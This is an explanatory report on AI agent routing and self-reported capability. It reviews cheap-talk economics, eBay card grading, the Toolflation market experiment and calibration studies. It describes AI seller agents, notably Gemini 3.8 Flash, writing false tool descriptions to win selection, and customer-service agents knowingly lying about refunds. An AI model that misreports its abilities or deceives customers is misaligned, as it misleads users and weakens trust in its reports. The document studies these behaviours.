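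Suppose three delegates all have a true quality of 0.70, and each publishes an honest test result that is typically off by 0.10 in either direction. The highest of the three results will average about 0.78, so a router that takes it at face value will overestimate the delegate's quality. The choice does no harm, though, because any of the three would have delivered 0.70. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this point in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), saying that a naive estimate of the outcome is too optimistic even though the decisions aren't bad.

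When options differ in quality, picking the highest noisy estimate normally beats chance by a wide margin. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities whose true effects varied about twice as much as the errors in the estimates. The top estimate was typically about 25% too high. The charity with that estimate was still the best one slightly more than half the time, and when it wasn't, it was usually in the top three.

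The errors do more damage if some options are harder to assess than others. In a second simulation, titotal made the errors four times as large for half the charities. One of these "speculative" charities had the top estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. A donor who ignored the speculative half saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the top estimate overall. Both halves were equally good on average, so this is a version of the lottery above, and choosing by estimate still beat choosing at random.

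That protection disappears if the worse options are also harder to assess. For example, a router might choose among ten well-tested delegates with a true quality of 0.80 and claims that are typically off by 0.02, and ten barely tested ones with a true quality of 0.60 and claims that are typically off by 0.20. Even if no delegate is biased, the highest claim comes from the barely tested group about three times in four, so the router's picks average about 0.65 in true quality, compared with 0.70 for random choice. The optimizer's curse can therefore push a router below chance when poor delegates are also poorly tested. A router that has only the scores couldn't distinguish this case from deliberate inflation.

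### Do real routers believe what they read?

Prakash programmed the router to take claims at face value. Wang's experiment is the best evidence here on whether a language model also does this when it reads ordinary descriptions. In each trial, a model received a request and two tool listings, and had to call one of the tools. Wang changed one listing at a time, for instance by adding praise such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", and showed every pair in both orders.

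Combining four kinds of praise raised a tool's share of picks by 44 percentage points in GPT-5.4-nano and 43 in GPT-5.4-mini, even though the praise contained no numbers and no claims about what the tool could do. In both models, adding a checkable fact, such as the resolution of the weather forecasts, raised the share about as much as adding one superlative.

Wang also tested cases where the praised tool couldn't do the job. Praise didn't sway either model when the tool covered the wrong region or language. It did sway them when the tool fell short of a numeric requirement, such as a tool that handles 5 MB files when the request involves a 300 MB file. Across the four main applications with numeric limits, stacked praise raised how often nano chose the inadequate tool from 16% to 51%. For mini, tested on two of the four, the rate rose from 0% to 21%.

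A random choice between two tools picks the inadequate one half the time. Nano did worse than that in two applications, choosing the inadequate tool in 80% of the file-management trials and 68% of the web-search trials. The praise was clearly responsible in web search, where nano chose the inadequate tool only 8% of the time without it. In file management, nano chose the inadequate tool 50% of the time even without the praise, apparently because it struggled to compare the file sizes. Mini never did worse than chance, although it came close in web search, at 43%.

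This looks like the provenance paradox in prose, but only for one small model and a few kinds of task. Wang separated numeric limits from the others after seeing the data, and calls the main results provisional until independent raters finish checking the praise phrases. OpenAI has since released more capable models, which may compare numbers better.

Models also differ in how easily praise sways them. In an earlier, exploratory test, Wang gave models a list of five tools, one of which was described in heavy sales language. DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini chose that tool every time, wherever it was on the list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 47% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The sales text was also longer and included words that hinted at ability, so not all of the effect was due to praise. A warning in the models' instructions that some tools came from commercial partners affected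 only Claude among the five models tested.

### Baseball cards on eBay

People can make the same mistake with their own money. The economists Jin and Kato (2006), in *Price, Quality and Reputation*, studied online auctions of collectible baseball cards, whose value depends heavily on their condition. For $6 to $20, professional graders rate a card's condition from 1 to 10 and seal the card in a plastic case. A buyer of an ungraded card has only a photograph and the seller's claim about its condition.

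Jin and Kato first watched 1,124 eBay auctions of five well-known cards in 2001. Ungraded cards whose sellers claimed a 9 or a 10 sold for 33% to 51% more than similar cards with claims below 9. They then bought ungraded cards themselves. Each week they bid on the card with the highest claim and on one with a middling claim or none, and they sent the cards that arrived to a professional grader.

| | Highest claims (53 cards) | Middling or no claims (47 cards) |
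|---|---|---|
| Average claim | 9.21 | 8.39 |
| Average grade, counting fraud as zero | 6.06 | 7.05 |
| Average grade of genuine cards | 7.30 | 7.37 |
| Never delivered or counterfeit | 9 | 2 |

Cards with the highest claims turned out worse than the sample as a whole, which averaged 6.53. Fraud accounted for the entire shortfall. Genuine cards in the two groups were in practically the same condition, so buyers could not use a high claim to judge a genuine card, only as a sign that the seller was more likely to be dishonest.

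The pattern of exaggeration matches the condition derived above. Nearly all sellers exaggerated, and even those who made modest claims sent genuine cards about one grade worse than claimed. If all sellers had exaggerated by one grade, the claims would still have ranked the cards correctly. But the genuine cards with the highest claims were 1.8 grades worse than claimed, and the sellers who made those claims were also the most likely to send a fake or nothing at all. They tended to have weaker reputations too. In the auctions that Jin and Kato watched, sellers who claimed a 9 or a 10 had average ratings of around 300, against roughly 700 to 2,000 for sellers with lower claims or none.

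These buyers relied less on self-reported quality than Prakash's router did. In May 2001, a Ken Griffey Jr. card with a professional grade of 10 sold for about $1,450, while ungraded copies that sellers called a 10 sold for an average of $94. Buyers evidently disbelieved most of the claim, but they still paid extra for it when it was worth nothing. Jin and Kato considered other explanations, such as a taste for gambling on a rare find, and concluded that some buyers probably underestimated the risk. They contrast these buyers with Akerlof's, who know how quality is distributed across the market.

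Akerlof's mechanism may have been at work in the same market. In the model from a companion study, *Dividing Online and Offline* (Jin and Kato, 2006), owners of the best cards have them graded and sell them online, mediocre cards stay in shops where buyers can inspect them, and the worst cards are sold online ungraded. The auction data fit the first part of the model, since two thirds of the cards on offer were graded and 88% of those had a grade of 8 or higher. Good cards had largely left the ungraded listings, but some buyers there still paid extra for cards with the highest claims of quality.

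## What happens when claims stop carrying information

The eBay buyers who paid extra for the highest claims did not allow enough for the sellers' motive to exaggerate. A buyer who allows for it fully may ignore the claims, and then exaggeration earns the seller nothing. Economists have worked out when cheap talk can still inform such a sceptical listener and when it conveys no information.

### Free claims that a sceptic can trust

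Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who doesn't. The sender sends a free message, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. If the two want somewhat different decisions, the sender won't reveal the exact truth, only the range in which it lies. The closer their interests are, the more the receiver can learn from the message. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the original proof, but the theorem was correct.

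In a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, a professor works through a numerical version that is easy to restate for delegates. Suppose a delegate's true quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the router's goal is to give it tasks whose difficulty matches its quality. The vendor wants tasks 0.1 harder than that, perhaps because harder tasks pay better.

A router can't rely on exact quality figures, because if it did, every vendor would add 0.1 to its own. But it can rely on a cruder message. Suppose vendors say "low" when quality is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise. The router then assigns tasks at the middle of the reported range, with difficulty 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A vendor whose delegate has quality 0.3 wants tasks of difficulty 0.40, midway between the two, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Vendors below 0.3 do better by saying "low", because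 tasks at 0.65 would be much too hard for their delegates.

The cut-off in this example equals 0.5 minus twice the vendor's bias, so it falls to zero as the bias rises to 0.25. At or above that bias, the router can learn nothing from the vendor's messages.

Vendors are honest here only because they don't want tasks that are far too hard. A vendor that earns a fee for every task and pays no penalty for failure wants as many tasks as it can get. The professor compares this extreme case to a firm asking job applicants how good they are, where "everyone's going to say they're a good employee".

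Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, study senders who want the same thing whatever the truth is, such as salespeople on commission. In equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing what they do, every message such a sender uses must serve it equally well, because otherwise it would send only the one that served it best. In one of their examples, a think tank wants a lawmaker to pass a reform. If only one reform is on offer, neither side can do better than it would with no information. A vendor with one delegate, asking for one kind of task, is in the same position.

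Vendors with more to describe can make more credible claims. In the lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), a seller has two goods whose values to the buyer are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The buyer will take at most one, and the seller doesn't mind which. If the seller says which is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The buyer can believe the recommendation because the seller would gain nothing by naming the wrong good. *Clearly Biased Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2008) shows that experts with obvious motives can communicate quite detailed information this way.

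A data tool could therefore credibly say that it is better at returning prices than reviews, if routers ask for both equally often. If nearly all routers want prices, every tool will claim to be best at prices. Wolitzky also doubts that this kind of honesty is robust. The truthful seller expects the same profit from either message, so a slightly higher profit on one good could decide which one it recommends.

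### Why routers trust every delegate at the average

Mittal proves a version of the job-applicant result for agent listings. In the model, providers come in two types, one more reliable than the other, and each provider knows its own type. Any provider can publish any listing for free. Routers know how common each type is and draw correct conclusions from what they read. A provider earns more the more reliable routers think it is. Under these assumptions, listings can't separate the two types in equilibrium (Theorem 1).

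The providers' choices are an equilibrium only if routers trust every listing in use equally. If routers instead gave more trust to delegates whose listing included the phrase "audit-grade accuracy", a provider without the phrase would have a reason to change its listing. Routers see only the listing, so the provider could add the phrase for free and earn more.

When claims carry no information, a correct router treats every delegate as having the population's average reliability. In a simulation accompanying the theorem, Mittal sets reliability at 0.92 for good providers and 0.55 for bad ones. If half the providers are of each type, routers estimate every provider's reliability at 0.735, which is 0.185 too low for the good ones and 0.185 too high for the bad ones. Mittal argues that good providers will then stop paying for reliability or leave.

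The theorem covers less than Mittal's description of it suggests. It puts trust on a single scale, so it doesn't cover claims about what a delegate is *relatively* good at. Mittal also calls today's protocols "faith-based" because they accept advertised ability at face value, but the routers in the theorem work out what a listing is worth given that anybody could have written it. The result therefore doesn't predict what routers that trust listings will do.

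### Chance as a floor

A sceptical router that learns nothing from the claims does no better than chance, but it shouldn't do worse. It can always ignore the claims and choose at random, which gives it the average quality of the pool. If it understands who makes which claims, it will depart from random choice only when it expects to gain. Wolitzky's slides state more generally that the receiver prefers any informative equilibrium to one in which the messages mean nothing. This guarantee holds only on average across tasks, and the pool's average quality can fall if good delegates leave.

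A router can therefore do reliably worse than random, as in the provenance paradox, only if it is credulous and the claims carry information. In Prakash's simulated pool, the three inflators always made the three highest claims, so the highest claims reliably indicated poor delegates. The credulous router took them as signs of quality. A router that knew the pattern could have skipped those three and chosen the delegate with the fourth-highest claim, who would have been the best honest delegate or one nearly as good.

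The paradox is less stable than pooling because it lasts only while routers fail to learn. If they learned to avoid the highest claims, the inflators would get no work and would have to lower their claims to blend in. Pooling persists even when routers understand the situation perfectly.

Suspicion guarantees the floor only if it is accurate. A router that rejected every delegate claiming more than 0.90 would do badly in a pool where the high claims were true.

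Language models seem to fall somewhere between credulous and sceptical. Besides Wang's results on praise, some evidence comes from haggling. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), pairs of models bargained over cheap groceries such as rice. In one condition, the seller knew both sides' price limits and the buyer knew only its own. A judge model rated the buyers' credulity at 2.25 to 2.58, on a scale where 2 means weighing claims critically and 4 means full trust. It rated the sellers' honesty at 1.04 to 1.25, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The buyers still got 58% to 70% of the gains from trade, because the sellers conceded too much. The sellers misled buyers about price limits, not quality, so the experiment shows only that mild credulity can be harmless when the other side bargains badly.

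### A market with real tools

Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, tested what happens when AI agents write tool listings and other AI agents choose from them. They used real tools from Apify, an online store for programs that collect data from websites. They searched the store for "Amazon" and "Instagram" and took the ten most used suitable tools for each.

Each question in the market asked for one fact about one product or account, such as a product's bestseller rank. There were 360 questions for Amazon, covering 12 kinds of fact about each of 30 products, and another 360 for Instagram. Before opening any market, Tang and colleagues ran every tool on every product and account and recorded which facts it returned, which took 600 runs and cost $8.94. This gave them a measure of each tool's true quality that didn't depend on its description.

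The tools varied widely. On Amazon, the best one could answer 92% of the questions and the second-best 83%, while four could answer none. One of those four was a database of sellers' contact details. A buyer choosing at random would succeed 28% of the time on Amazon and 35% on Instagram. A buyer that always picked a suitable tool would succeed 98% of the time on Amazon and 94% on Instagram.

Each tool had a seller agent that could rewrite the tool's description but not change the tool itself. In every round, the seller saw its tool's original description, the inputs the tool accepts, and one real output record. It also saw every tool's current description and how often buyers had chosen each tool in the previous round. The seller's objective, stated in one sentence, was to be selected more often in the next round. Its instructions didn't mention honesty or suggest exaggerating.

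The buyers saw only the sellers' code names and descriptions of up to 300 characters, in a new random order for each question. One buyer was Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, and the other was Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. Each market had one buyer, which answered all the questions, and ten sellers, which all ran on the same one of five models. Combining the two platforms, five seller models and two buyers gave 20 markets. Each market ran for 20 rounds. The sellers used their original descriptions in the first round and could rewrite them before each later round.

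### Mild and severe inflation

Over time, the descriptions claimed more kinds of fact in all 20 markets. Tang and colleagues counted an overclaim whenever a description listed a fact that the tool returned for fewer than half of the products or accounts. On Amazon, the original descriptions averaged 0.4 overclaims each. By the last five rounds, the average was between 0.9 and 1.6 under four of the seller models and 5.6 under Gemini 3.8 Flash. On Instagram, the average rose from 0.2 to between 0.4 and 1.0 under the same four models, and to 4.4 under Gemini.

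The four milder models mostly added facts that appeared in the output record given to the seller, so most of the growth under them doesn't look like lying. Tang and colleagues also counted unsupported claims, meaning facts missing from that record. In the final round, these models averaged at most 0.8 per description, compared with 0.5 in the original descriptions on Amazon and none on Instagram. A seller whose record includes one product with a specification table may have no evidence that the tool rarely returns one.

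The Gemini sellers made far more unsupported claims, averaging 4.7 per description on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram. About half of their claims did not appear in their own evidence. Gemini 3.8 Flash also counted the claims, but a second judge, Claude Opus 5, agreed with 97% to 99% of its decisions in a random sample.

The Gemini sellers also copied the most popular descriptions. In one Amazon round, the descriptions of six tools opened with the same sentence as that of the product scraper their sellers had imitated. Nobody chose the contact database while its seller described it accurately. When the seller presented it as a product scraper in round four, it got 10 of the 360 questions, and later up to 53. The seller twice went back to an accurate description, and each time nobody chose the tool until the seller restored the false one.

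The table covers the last five rounds. The best tool's share is an average over the two buyer agents, and the ranges show each buyer's success.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Amazon: best tool's share | Amazon: buyers' success | Instagram: best tool's share | Instagram: buyers' success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vendors | 63% | 87–89% | 80% | 74–80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 91–92% | 75% | 78–92% |
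| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 83–93% | 65% | 89–92% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 89–94% | 43% | 90–93% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 87–90% | 86% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 29–31% | 16% | 40% |

Under Gemini, buyers' success fell from about 89% to 30% on Amazon and from 77% to 40% on Instagram. Buyers picked the first tool listed 61% to 79% of the time, compared with 8% to 25% in the other markets. The collapse began within five rounds on Amazon, while on Instagram it took five rounds with one buyer and eleven with the other.

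### Harm to the best seller and harm to buyers

The most capable tool lost at least ten percentage points of its share in seven of the ten combinations of seller model and platform, but buyers were clearly worse off in only two, both with Gemini as the seller model. In the DeepSeek markets on Amazon, the most capable tool's share fell from 63% to 21%, a drop that would lose a real vendor two thirds of its business. Buyers succeeded about as often as before because they chose other capable tools. In every market with mild inflation, the four weakest tools together got at most 18 of the 7,200 choices.

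Buyers could not see most of the best tool's advantage. A list of the facts a tool returns shows whether it scrapes products or reviews, but not whether a product scraper answers 92% of questions or 83%. Buyers lose little by sending work to the runner-up, but the best vendor loses a great deal.

Inflation may not have caused all of that loss, either. Under the milder models, sellers mostly replaced vague or incomplete descriptions with lists of facts that their tools returned at least sometimes. When the seller of a good rival tool starts describing it properly, that tool will take some of the leader's work without any dishonesty. Buyers were more successful at the end than at the start in 11 of the 16 markets with milder models, and fuller descriptions probably helped them match tools to questions.

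The averages also hide large differences between buyers. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the Amazon descriptions, the best tool ended with 90% of Claude Code's choices but only 8% of Codex's. Tang and colleagues repeated only two of the 20 markets, so a rerun could considerably change many of the shares in the table. The evidence for the collapse under Gemini is much stronger, because it happened on both platforms, with both buyers and in every repeat.

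### How well the theories fit

The outcome under Gemini is close to what Mittal's theorem predicts. If buyers can't tell ten tools apart, each tool should get about a tenth of the work. The best Amazon tool got 11%. The contact database got 40 questions in one late round and 35 in the last, compared with an equal share of 36. Success on Amazon ended up almost exactly at chance. On Instagram it stayed five points above chance, so the descriptions there may still have carried a little information.

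Success showed no lasting fall below chance. One of the four runs with Gemini sellers on Amazon averaged 26%, two points below the random rate, but success in that run typically varied by 11 points between rounds. The conditions for the provenance paradox were also missing, because it requires poor delegates to claim more than good ones. The best Amazon tool could truthfully claim nearly everything buyers asked for, so the poor tools could match its description but had little room to claim more.

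Buyers fell back on list position, which amounted to random choice only because Tang and colleagues shuffled the list for every question. The buyers' chance-level results therefore don't prove they were sceptical. In Wang's tests, GPT-5.4-nano tended to pick the first listing, except when one tool clearly covered the wrong region or language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second of two neutral listings.

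In a store with a fixed order, the habit of picking the first tool could push buyers well above or below chance. Suppose buyers on Amazon took the first tool 70% of the time and otherwise chose at random. They would succeed about 73% of the time if the best tool were listed first, but only about 8% of the time if the contact database were. Identical descriptions therefore guarantee the sceptical router at least chance-level success only if it also breaks ties fairly.

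The theory is much worse at predicting what sellers do. Buyers never asked for sellers' contact details, so an accurate description of the database got no selections while a false one got dozens. This clearly violated Lipnowski and Ravid's condition that all messages in use must earn the seller the same payoff, and a seller that cared only about being chosen should have switched to the false description. With Claude Code as the buyer, only the Gemini seller switched. When the other four models were the sellers, the database finished the run with an accurate description and no selections.

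One explanation is that these models acquired a reluctance to make false statements in training. Cheap-talk theory leaves out any such disincentive to lie, but *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* develops the theory for senders who have one. If the reluctance is strong enough, the models' claims can carry information even when nobody checks them.

The experiment can't rule out that the milder sellers were poor strategists. They had no memory of earlier rounds, so they couldn't compare an old description with its results, but they could see which descriptions were winning and didn't copy them. In a ten-round rerun on Amazon, Tang and colleagues added a sentence telling sellers that their revenue depended entirely on being selected. GPT-5.6 Sol's claims remained mild, which fits restraint better than a lack of motive, while Gemini's became more inflated. When the added sentence asked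 for accuracy instead, Gemini's inflation became mild too.

### What the market left out

Tang and colleagues compare the severe markets to Akerlof's, since buyers couldn't recognise good tools and vendors gained nothing from quality. But there were no prices, as in Prakash's simulation. Buyers believed every tool cost the same, and descriptions couldn't mention cost, so a doubtful buyer could only choose a different tool.

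Sellers also couldn't enter or leave, so this wasn't adverse selection either. The experiment didn't test whether the vendor of a good tool that loses work would give up or spend less on the tool.

The experiment also left out reputation and memory. Buyers saw no vendor names or usage counts and started afresh with every question. Each session ended when the buyer called a tool, before it could see whether the tool had returned anything. A real agent would notice an empty answer and, if it had memory, could drop the four useless Amazon tools after a few failed calls. The experiment therefore probably overstates how long the damage from such tools would last. The wrong summary of the indemnification clauses is a harder case, because the planner that received it saw no sign that the summary was wrong and so had no failure to remember.

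All ten sellers in each market used the same model, so the experiment also doesn't show what would happen if one seller inflated its claims heavily while the other nine showed restraint. Real stores will contain such mixtures, which are closer to the pools where choosing the seller with the highest claim does worse than choosing at random. A model that stays honest among copies of itself might behave differently when a rival is visibly winning with false claims.

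Other simulations include prices. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates markets for services whose customers can't judge what treatment they need. Competition between AI sellers pushed most prices down to between 2.7 and 4.7, compared with roughly 5.2 to 5.8 in an earlier experiment with people, and a much larger share of the trade went to a single seller. Fraud was often close to its maximum when the sellers were self-interested or had no stated objective. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), sellers can make free announcements and back a listing with a warranty. Its theory predicts that buyers will ignore the announcements and respond to the warranty, because a seller that breaks it loses money.

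## Deliberate inflation and honest overconfidence

A warranty deters a false claim only if the seller knows that the claim is false. Akerlof's first premise is that sellers know the quality of what they sell. This premise fits AI delegates less well than it fits car owners, because a delegate's claim can be too high for three reasons.

Suppose the contract summariser gets 70% of its summaries right and its listing says 95%.

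- The delegate may know that the true figure is about 70% and overstate it to win work. "Know" here means only that the model gives roughly the right figure when it has nothing to gain from a higher one.
- It may be sincerely wrong, and would say 95% even with nothing to gain.
- The vendor may have written the figure for a delegate that has no view of itself. A currency converter can't estimate its own accuracy, and a vendor may never have asked a language model to try.

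One claim can mix deceit and error. Suppose a model reports 95% when the true figure is 70%. If it would answer 85% to a neutral question, then 15 of the 25 points of inflation are sincere error and the other 10 are deliberate. The router receives only the 95% figure, so it cannot separate the two.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is well calibrated if its stated chances of success match its results, so that it completes about 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance. Overconfidence is the average stated chance minus the actual success rate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 older models. They stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by nine percentage points.

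Discrimination is how well an agent's stated chances of success separate the tasks it completes from the tasks it fails. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that states 95% for every task it completes and 90% for every task it fails has perfect discrimination but may be very badly calibrated.

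A router that picks the highest claim needs the claims to be in the right order, so overconfidence alone does not make its choices worse. The two invented pools below contain the same three delegates, and the claims in both are too high by 0.20 on average.

| Delegate | True quality | Claim in pool A | Claim in pool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Middling | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
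| Weak | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

A credulous router gets 0.70 from pool A, the best result available. It gets 0.50 from pool B, less than the 0.60 it would average by choosing at random.

The weak delegate is the most overconfident in both pools, but it ranks above the strong delegate only in pool B. There it overstates its quality by 0.24 more than the strong delegate does, which outweighs the 0.20 gap in their actual quality. The ranking condition behind the provenance paradox is that the extra inflation exceeds the quality gap, and it applies whether or not anyone is lying.

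### How models rate their own chances

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems, and separately had them try to solve the problems. All the models were overconfident, although most gave higher chances to the problems they could solve. Larger and newer models were generally no better, except that Anthropic's Claude models became less overconfident as they became more capable.

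Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 repairs to real software and asked each model for a new estimate of its chance of success after every step. They expected the estimates to improve once a model had started work, but the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 harder software tasks. One agent did each task, and other agents running on the same model estimated its chance of success. Some estimated before the attempt and others after reading the finished code. A third group was told to look for bugs before estimating. In the table, the estimates before the task and after a search for bugs are calculated by adding the published overconfidence to the true success rate.

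| Model | True success | Estimate before the task | Estimate after an ordinary review | Estimate after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |

Gemini has the lowest success rate and the highest estimate in every column. A router that hired the model with the highest average estimate would get 22% of tasks done, compared with 28% for a random choice. Kaddour and colleagues didn't run such a router, but their figures meet the conditions for the provenance paradox without any vendor or planted liar. The sample is small. Gemini and Claude differ by only five tasks, so a rerun could easily reverse their order. The 13-task gap between Gemini and GPT is somewhat more reliable.

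Seeing the finished work didn't help the agents judge it. After an ordinary review, the models' AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58, slightly below their scores before the attempt. In one case, an agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because it wasn't sure it could find the exact name of a browser setting. A reviewer then read a plausible-looking solution and raised the estimate to 82%, but the solution failed. Fluent but wrong contract summaries could easily mislead a reviewer in the same way.

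Models may also favour their own work. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers presented as a user's. This preference can't be the whole explanation, because Kaddour and colleagues found that Gemini rated GPT's code 19 points higher than its own.

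### Models released later in 2026

Overconfidence has persisted in newer models. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared a large model, GLM-5.2, with two small ones on tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a terminal. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone, then made up to 32 attempts at each task. The claims below are again the true success rate plus the published overconfidence.

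| Model | Easier tasks: true success | Easier tasks: average claim | Harder tasks: true success | Harder tasks: average claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

A router choosing among all three by average claim would correctly pick GLM-5.2. If only the small models were available, it would pick Qwen3.5-9B and do worse than picking at random on both sets of tasks. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal work, so the router would be picking the model without the improvement. Qwen's three-point lead in average claim on the easier tasks could be due to chance, but its seven-point lead on the harder ones is more convincing.

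A single estimate can also mislead much more than the averages suggest. On one of the harder tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B each estimated its own chance of success at 88%. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

Weaker models can be more overconfident even if nothing pushes them to exaggerate. Michael and colleagues found that models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, models guessed how long a person would live and stated the chance that the guess was close enough. On the hardest questions, they stated 34% on average, when the true chance was about 10%. If confidence responds only weakly to difficulty, it falls less than accuracy as tasks get harder. The same task is harder for a weaker model, so it should overstate its chance of success by more. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) reports this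 pattern across six models answering programming questions.

Good models can also underrate themselves. In the preliminary study *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs and then rate their own work. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both overrated their scores by about 20 points. Of two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overrated itself, while Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself by more than 10 points. Opus 5 scored higher, at 96.8% to Sol's 82.0%, but Sol would have to overrate itself by only about five points for its average claim to match that of Opus 5. An underconfident agent can therefore lose work to a worse one that overrates itself only slightly.

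### Comparing claims across models

Researchers usually measure discrimination within one model, by checking whether the model reports higher confidence on tasks it completes than on tasks it fails. On that basis, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' confidence scores are useful for ranking but need correction before being read as probabilities. A router, however, compares several delegates on the same task, and each may use its own scale.

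In the lifespan test, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had almost the same accuracy, 53% and 54%, but their average stated confidence was 80% and 50%. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) had models predict whether they would refuse a request. When Llama 405B gave its highest confidence rating, it was right 76.3% of the time, less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 was across all its predictions.

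Models can use different confidence scales even when nobody asks them to describe themselves. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) measures confidence from the probabilities models assign to their possible answers. One model was right 79% of the time with an average confidence of 0.98, while another was right 78% of the time with an average confidence of 0.51.

*What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested routing by confidence. Several agents running on the same model discussed a problem. Before each turn, every agent gave an answer and a confidence score, and the most confident one spoke next. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on olympiad mathematics, this rule selected a correct answer 49.7% of the time, against 49.0% for a random choice. With Google's Gemma 4 31B, the rule did 5.6 points worse than random on one set of questions and 11.2 points worse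 on another. The random choice drew only from answers that the software could read, which may have given it a small advantage.

A side experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows why good discrimination between tasks may not help a router. They trained a program to predict which answers were correct, and it was much more accurate than the agents' own confidence, with an AUROC of 0.81 compared with 0.72. Yet when it chose the speaker, it selected a correct answer only 49.9% of the time. Its best predictor was the length of the discussion, which is the same for every agent in a given turn. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, found a similar limit within one model. Training taught an agent to recognise which tasks it would fail, but it remained much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

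Calibrating agents' stated confidence with a single rule doesn't correct their ranking. Jiang and colleagues replaced each stated confidence with the success rate that usually went with it, which cut the average calibration error from 0.278 to 0.008. But they used the same rule for every agent, and it never reversed the order of two scores, so a wrong answer that scored above a right one could at best end up tied with it. A separate correction for each delegate could rank different models correctly. It would require a record of each delegate's results, and a router with that record would hardly need the delegates' own claims.

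The optimizer's curse also makes selected claims look inflated. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports 126 runs in which a model scored several candidate answers and kept the highest-scoring one. In every run, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew with the number of candidates.

### Do models act on their estimates?

The studies of self-assessment did not reward high estimates, which suggests that the errors were sincere. A stronger test is whether a model will risk money on its own estimate. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. The model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 if it succeeded and losing $1 if it failed. Half of the tasks were within its ability. The instructions advised it to decline any contract it wasn't confident about, and it was told the result of each one it accepted.

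In nearly all cases, the models accepted a contract if their stated chance of success was above some threshold and declined it otherwise. A model that stated 80% but expected to fail should have declined. The pattern therefore supports the view that the estimates were sincere, but the models gave the estimate and the decision in a single line, so they may just have been keeping the two consistent.

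The models remained overconfident even after losses. By the ninth contract, every model's average estimate was still above 50%. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more as they went on, mainly because they declined more contracts. They became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero.

### False statements by models that know the truth

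To show that a falsehood is deliberate, a researcher must first establish that the model knows the truth. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) does this with 18 models acting as customer-service agents. Each case includes a written policy and a customer's record. The model first answers a neutral question, such as whether the customer is entitled to a refund. If it answers correctly, it then deals with the customer under instructions that favour the company but never mention lying. Another model judges the conversation and must quote any false claim word for word.

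GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 never lied to a customer who was owed something, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 52% to 54% of such cases. The average across all models was about 24%, and it rose to about 69% when the instructions told them to lie. Customers' trust had little effect on how often models lied, but among the 11 models that lied most, the lies' success rate rose from about 18% with the most suspicious customers to 58% with the most trusting. Routers that trust agents' claims about themselves might also be easier to deceive.

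The test shows that some models will assert what they have just identified as false because it suits the company they work for, and writing a flattering agent card is a similar task. But these lies were about what a company owed its customers, and the incentive was a business goal in the instructions, with no payment to the model, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would knowingly overstate its own ability.

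Agents that rarely or never lie can still sincerely overrate their own work. GLM-5.2 never lied in this test but overestimated its success on terminal tasks by 13 to 15 points. GPT-5.5 never lied either, and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, yet both overrated their rebuilt programs by about 20 points.

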